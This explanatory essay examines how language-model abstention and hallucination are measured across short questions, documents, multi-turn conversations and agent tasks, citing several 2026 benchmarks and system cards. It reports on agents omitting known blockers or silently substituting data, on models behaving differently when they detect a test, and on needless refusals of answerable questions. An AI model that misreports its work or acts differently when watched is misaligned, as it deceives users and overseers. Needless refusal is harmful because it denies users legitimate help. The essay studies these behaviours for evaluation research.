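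The three versions gave −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points for abstaining, which should have made answering worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. Yet in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, the model answered more questions when abstaining earned more points. Changing the reward for abstaining in training had as little effect on caution as changing the penalty in a prompt.

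Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, identify one possible reason. This kind of training samples several replies to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sampled reply is an answer, a higher penalty for answering lowers all the scores equally, so each reply's score relative to the average stays the same. The penalty affects what the model learns only when some of the replies are abstentions. In their experiments with Qwen3-14B, three variations on the training gave inconclusive results that changed direction between runs.

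### More correct answers at the same error rate

A convincing improvement would keep more correct answers at the same error rate on questions not used in training. To show that the model had become better at abstaining rather than more knowledgeable, researchers would also have to hold the candidate answers fixed or separate the two effects as Zhang and colleagues did.

Many promising methods have not yet been shown to make models abstain better rather than only more often. *Answering the Wrong Question* (Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model reconstructs the question from its own written reasoning and abstains if the result differs too much from the original. The method beat five others in 33 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The comparison measured the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain, but did not match how often each method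 answered. A model that would get 70% of the questions wrong could score 70% on this measure by declining every question.

Terven and colleagues come closer. Besides training Qwen3-14B to abstain, they left the original model unchanged and trained a separate selector to judge its answers. The selector learned from 8,000 answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions, each marked right or wrong. They compared it with a filter based on the original model's own estimate that its answer was true, using the same answers to 2,000 new questions. With both set to show only answers rated above 65%, the results per hundred questions were:

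| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidence filter | 31 | 9 | 60 |
| Learned selector | 34 | 7 | 59 |

The selector kept more correct answers and let through fewer wrong ones. The candidate answers were identical, so the gain can't have come from better answering. AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.85, so the improvement didn't depend on one choice of threshold. Refitting the original filter with the same 8,000 labels gave almost no improvement.

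The difference looks larger when averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%. The share of questions answered rose from 20.2% with the original filter to 30.9% with the selector, and the error rate among answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. But at the 85% threshold the original filter showed only two of its 2,000 answers, which exaggerates the selector's advantage in coverage.

The selector was less useful on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. It still ranked answers better than the original filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65. Averaged over the same two thresholds, it gave about five correct answers and four wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with four and seven for the filter. But four errors in nine answers is far too many for a system meant to answer only when it is at least 65% likely to be right, and it scored below always abstaining. Some of those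 errors were correct answers that the automatic grader marked wrong because of their form. After the researchers corrected the cases they had reviewed, the score was still slightly negative, with a margin of error that included zero. The selector's probabilities, which Terven and colleagues had calibrated on TriviaQA, were therefore not a reliable guide to when to answer NQ-Open questions.

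## Whether short-question scores carry over to documents, conversations and agents

The selector that Terven and colleagues trained on TriviaQA worked less well on NQ-Open, although both are sets of short factual questions. People often use language models for tasks even less like TriviaQA, such as summarizing a contract, discussing a diagnosis over several turns, or updating a spreadsheet as an agent. For these tasks, it isn't obvious what a refusal rate should count.

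### What to count when an answer has many parts

Suppose a user asks for a note on a minor painter that covers ten facts, of which the model knows four. It admits that it doesn't know when she married and invents the other five. A tester who scores the whole note could count it as an answer, because the model wrote it, or as an abstention, because it admits ignorance. The refusal rate would be 0% or 100%, and the five inventions wouldn't show up in either figure. Counting by claim gives four correct answers, five confident fabrications and one abstention, so the model admitted ignorance of one of the six facts it didn't know.

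Each setting needs its own unit:

| Setting | Unit | Example of a gap | Confident substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer or conversation | Claim: one statement a tester can check | The model never learned the painter's birthplace | It names a town |
| Document | Field: one item the user wants from the text | The invoice has no due date | It fills in a date |
| Agent | Step: one action the task requires | A file is missing | It uses other data and doesn't mention it |

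A tester can then report two rates for any of them:

- Gaps admitted = gaps the model points out / all gaps
- Needless abstentions = units the model wrongly leaves open / all units without a gap

Suppose an agent has to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the March file is missing. The agent uses February's figure for March and reports a total. It has finished the task and refused nothing, but a step-by-step count would show 11 files read and one gap that it did not disclose. Disclosing the gap would have told the user which figure to replace, even though the total would have been no more accurate.

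Fields and steps are easier to score than claims because the user names the fields and the task fixes most of the steps. A tester can therefore remove one item and know where the gap is. In an open-ended answer, the model chooses what to cover, so a tester who checks only what it wrote will miss what it left out.

### Documents with something wrong in them

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 models on questions about documents supplied in the prompt. They began with 200 questions that leading models answered correctly, half based on a single document and half on several. They then damaged the questions or documents in 176 ways. One question was about when the East India Company took control of India. They made it ambiguous by shortening the name to "the company" and adding a sentence about the Dutch East India Company.

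The damage was slight, moderate or severe. A model should answer despite slight damage but decline at the other two levels. Four language models produced the damaged versions, and all four had to approve each one. A human expert checked 180 from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-document versions and 88.3% of the others.

Each model was prompted to either answer or give a code for its reason for declining. The table shows the average rate, across models, of answering when they should have declined.

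| Flaw | Example | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be British or Dutch | 50% | 32% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12% | 44% |
| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 12% | 57% |
| False premise | The question assumes a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4% | 12% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the text gives two salaries | 6% | 53% |
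| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the text gives only their sizes | 10% | 33% |

Models also often refused needlessly, declining 34% of the slightly damaged questions in the single-document set and 46% in the other. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the single-document questions it should have declined, but it declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. On that set, models that made fewer errors of one kind tended to make more of the other (correlation −0.78).

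The rise from 12% to 57% for missing information suggests that results from simpler tests may not carry over. When a marker such as "[REDACTED]" shows where text is missing, models almost always detect the gap. With several documents, a model has more related material from which to build an answer, and Muhamed and colleagues found cases where an irrelevant passage misled the model. In one, a passage about charging fouls in sport distracted it from a passage about credit charges. But the two sets came from different sources, so the number of documents may not explain the whole difference. Pan and colleagues' Refusal Index also fell when the supplied passages lacked the answer.

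The study's main result, that no model exceeded 50% "refusal accuracy" with several documents, sounds worse than it is because a refusal counts as accurate only if the model also gives the expected reason. On single-document questions at the wrong level of detail, models declined 94% of the time but chose the expected reason code only 8% of the time, mostly reporting missing information instead. That reason can still be true, as when a model tells a user that two salaries are not enough information to work out a city's average income.

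The best model also changed between the two sets. Claude 4 Sonnet led on single documents with a refusal accuracy of 73.0%, but scored 36.1% on multiple documents, where DeepSeek-R1 led with 47.4%. Answering more questions correctly did not predict higher refusal accuracy either. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, the 70-billion-parameter model had about three times the refusal accuracy of the 8-billion one, but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The scores are out of date, since all the models are from 2025 or earlier, but if the ranking changes between two document tests, trivia scores are a poor way to predict how models will rank on documents.

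### Conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer exchanges. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two replies, another language model writes a follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. The model being tested is prompted to cite a source for each factual claim.

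For the first three subjects, an automated judge extracts claims from the replies, searches the web for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

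The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.0% of decisions about references and 87.9% of decisions about content. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. That check covered only about 120 claims, all from research questions.

These are some of the average hallucination rates from February 2026. All of these models now have successors.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
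|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| GPT-5, thinking | 64.8% | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | – |

Search helped much more with finding sources than with reporting what they contain. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's reference failures from 28.1% of claims to 6.4%. Content failures, where the cited source doesn't support the claim, fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs, the format of many papers, from the links they found. With search, GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose from 33.5% to 35.6%, and Opus's rate on programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

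None of these figures is a rate of false statements, because a claim can be true even if the cited paper doesn't support it, and a model without search has to cite from memory. The averages also mix two units, since the judge counts claims in the other subjects but whole replies in programming, where one invented package, import or function call marks the reply as a hallucination.

The rate also doesn't measure what a model leaves out. Fan and colleagues check up to five randomly chosen claims per reply and argue that this limits the advantage of writing fewer, less informative claims. Sampling does stop long replies from dominating the average, but a random sample has the same expected error rate as the full reply, so a model that sticks to safe claims still gets a better score. A model that openly admits a gap gains only by making one fewer claim that could be wrong.

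In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose over the three turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because the requests became narrower. Testing each question in a fresh conversation would miss both effects.

### The same models on short questions

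Fan and colleagues also gave models 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. The models abstained much more often than in the long answers. They declined questions about invented artworks and papers more often than questions about real but little-known ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data contains traces of the real items, which encourage the models to guess. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more, especially on little-known items, but made DeepSeek's model abstain less.

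The higher abstention rate on short questions suggests that a model that declines trivia questions may not do the same in a long answer. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of length. The short questions covered different facts, some of them invented, so abstaining was the right response to more of them. The long answers also had to include citations.

Claude Haiku 4.5's ranking against GPT-5 depends on the measure. When AA-Omniscience launched, Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26%, against 81% for GPT-5 at its high setting. On HalluHard, Haiku did worse than GPT-5, with 79.5% against 64.8%. This doesn't show that Haiku was less cautious in conversation, because HalluHard checks only the claims a model makes. The closest match on AA-Omniscience is the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. Leaving partly correct answers aside, that share was about 58% for Haiku and 56%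 for GPT-5. Haiku's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was low because it often declined to answer. HalluHard gives no direct credit for declining, so these scores don't show how often Haiku admitted gaps in conversation.

### Agents that leave out what went wrong

An agent can be right to accept a task and still fail to report a problem it meets along the way. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, reports that both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

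OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section titled "Blocker Deception", and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), summarizing the card's findings, describes the models as more likely to omit "known obstacles". The word "known" matters for the dispute over honesty. Researchers have to look inside a model to learn whether it registered that it didn't know a birthplace, but when an agent tries to open a missing file, the error message is in its log. If the agent then reports the work as complete, it can't be excused on the ground that it had no sign of a problem. But the log doesn't prove that the agent meant to mislead, because the agent could also have lost the detail while condensing hours of work into a short report.

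The added instructions, like prompts for abstention, might help an agent recognise which obstacles matter, or they might only make it report more of everything. If an agent lists every failed command, a reader may overlook the missing March file among dozens of trivial errors. To tell which effect the instructions have, testers would need matched tasks in which nothing goes wrong or the agent fully solves the problem. The instructions may also be absent when a customer runs the same model in another tool.

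Mowshowitz also relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If a model reports problems more carefully during tests, the omissions could be more common in ordinary work, though these signs alone don't show how much more common.

### The case that search hides the problem

One objection to testing models with tools is that a correct final answer may show only that the search worked. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, and the benchmark itself has an estimated error rate of about 3%. A score this high gives almost no information about what the model does when it can't find the answer.

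Search can also hide large differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists results for models from late 2025. On questions answered from memory, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, a gap of 46 points. On a separate set of questions answered with search, they scored 83.8% and 73.2%, a gap of 11 points.

Suppose two agents with search each answer 95 of 100 questions correctly. On the other five, one reports that it found nothing and the other invents an answer. A net score would separate them, but five cases are too few to judge by. An agent that invents an answer half the time it finds nothing would, by chance, do so in all five cases or none about 6% of the time. A tester who wants more cases has to create them by blocking pages, deleting files or disabling the search. OpenAI's October 2026 system card, *GPT-6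 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, lists "Broken Search Tool" among its alignment tests.

A developer can reply that people now use these models with retrieval, so a test without tools measures a weakness that users of the finished product rarely meet. Choosing to search can itself be a good response to not knowing, as it is when a pharmacist looks up a dose.

The reply is right about where to test, but models still need to be tested on how they handle missing evidence. GPT-5.2's results on research questions show that a model can find a real paper and attribute to it something it doesn't contain. That error may be harder to notice than a wrong answer from memory, because the cited paper exists. Search also can't find a file nobody saved or a fact nobody published. A fair test would leave the tools on and remove the evidence for a known share of the items.

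### How to test whether the scores carry over

Researchers could settle much of this by testing the same models on the same facts in several formats: a short question, a field to fill in from documents, part of a long answer in the third turn of a conversation, and something an agent has to look up during a task. In each format, some of the facts would be available and others would not. The researchers would record how often each model admitted a gap and how often it abstained needlessly, and would count hedged answers separately.

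Short-question scores would be useful predictors if models that more often admit they don't know the answer to a short question also did so when working with documents, in conversations and as agents, without needlessly abstaining more often. The relationship would have to remain after researchers controlled for accuracy, and it should also hold for models released after they had fixed their prediction. They would need to test many models, because with only 15, a correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8, so there could be no relationship or a very strong one.

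A correlation across models could still come from general caution, so the researchers should also compare individual facts. If a model declines to name a painter's birthplace when asked directly, it should not state one in a biography either. The most direct test would be to train one copy of a model to abstain better on short questions, leave another unchanged, and give both the sales task with the March file missing.
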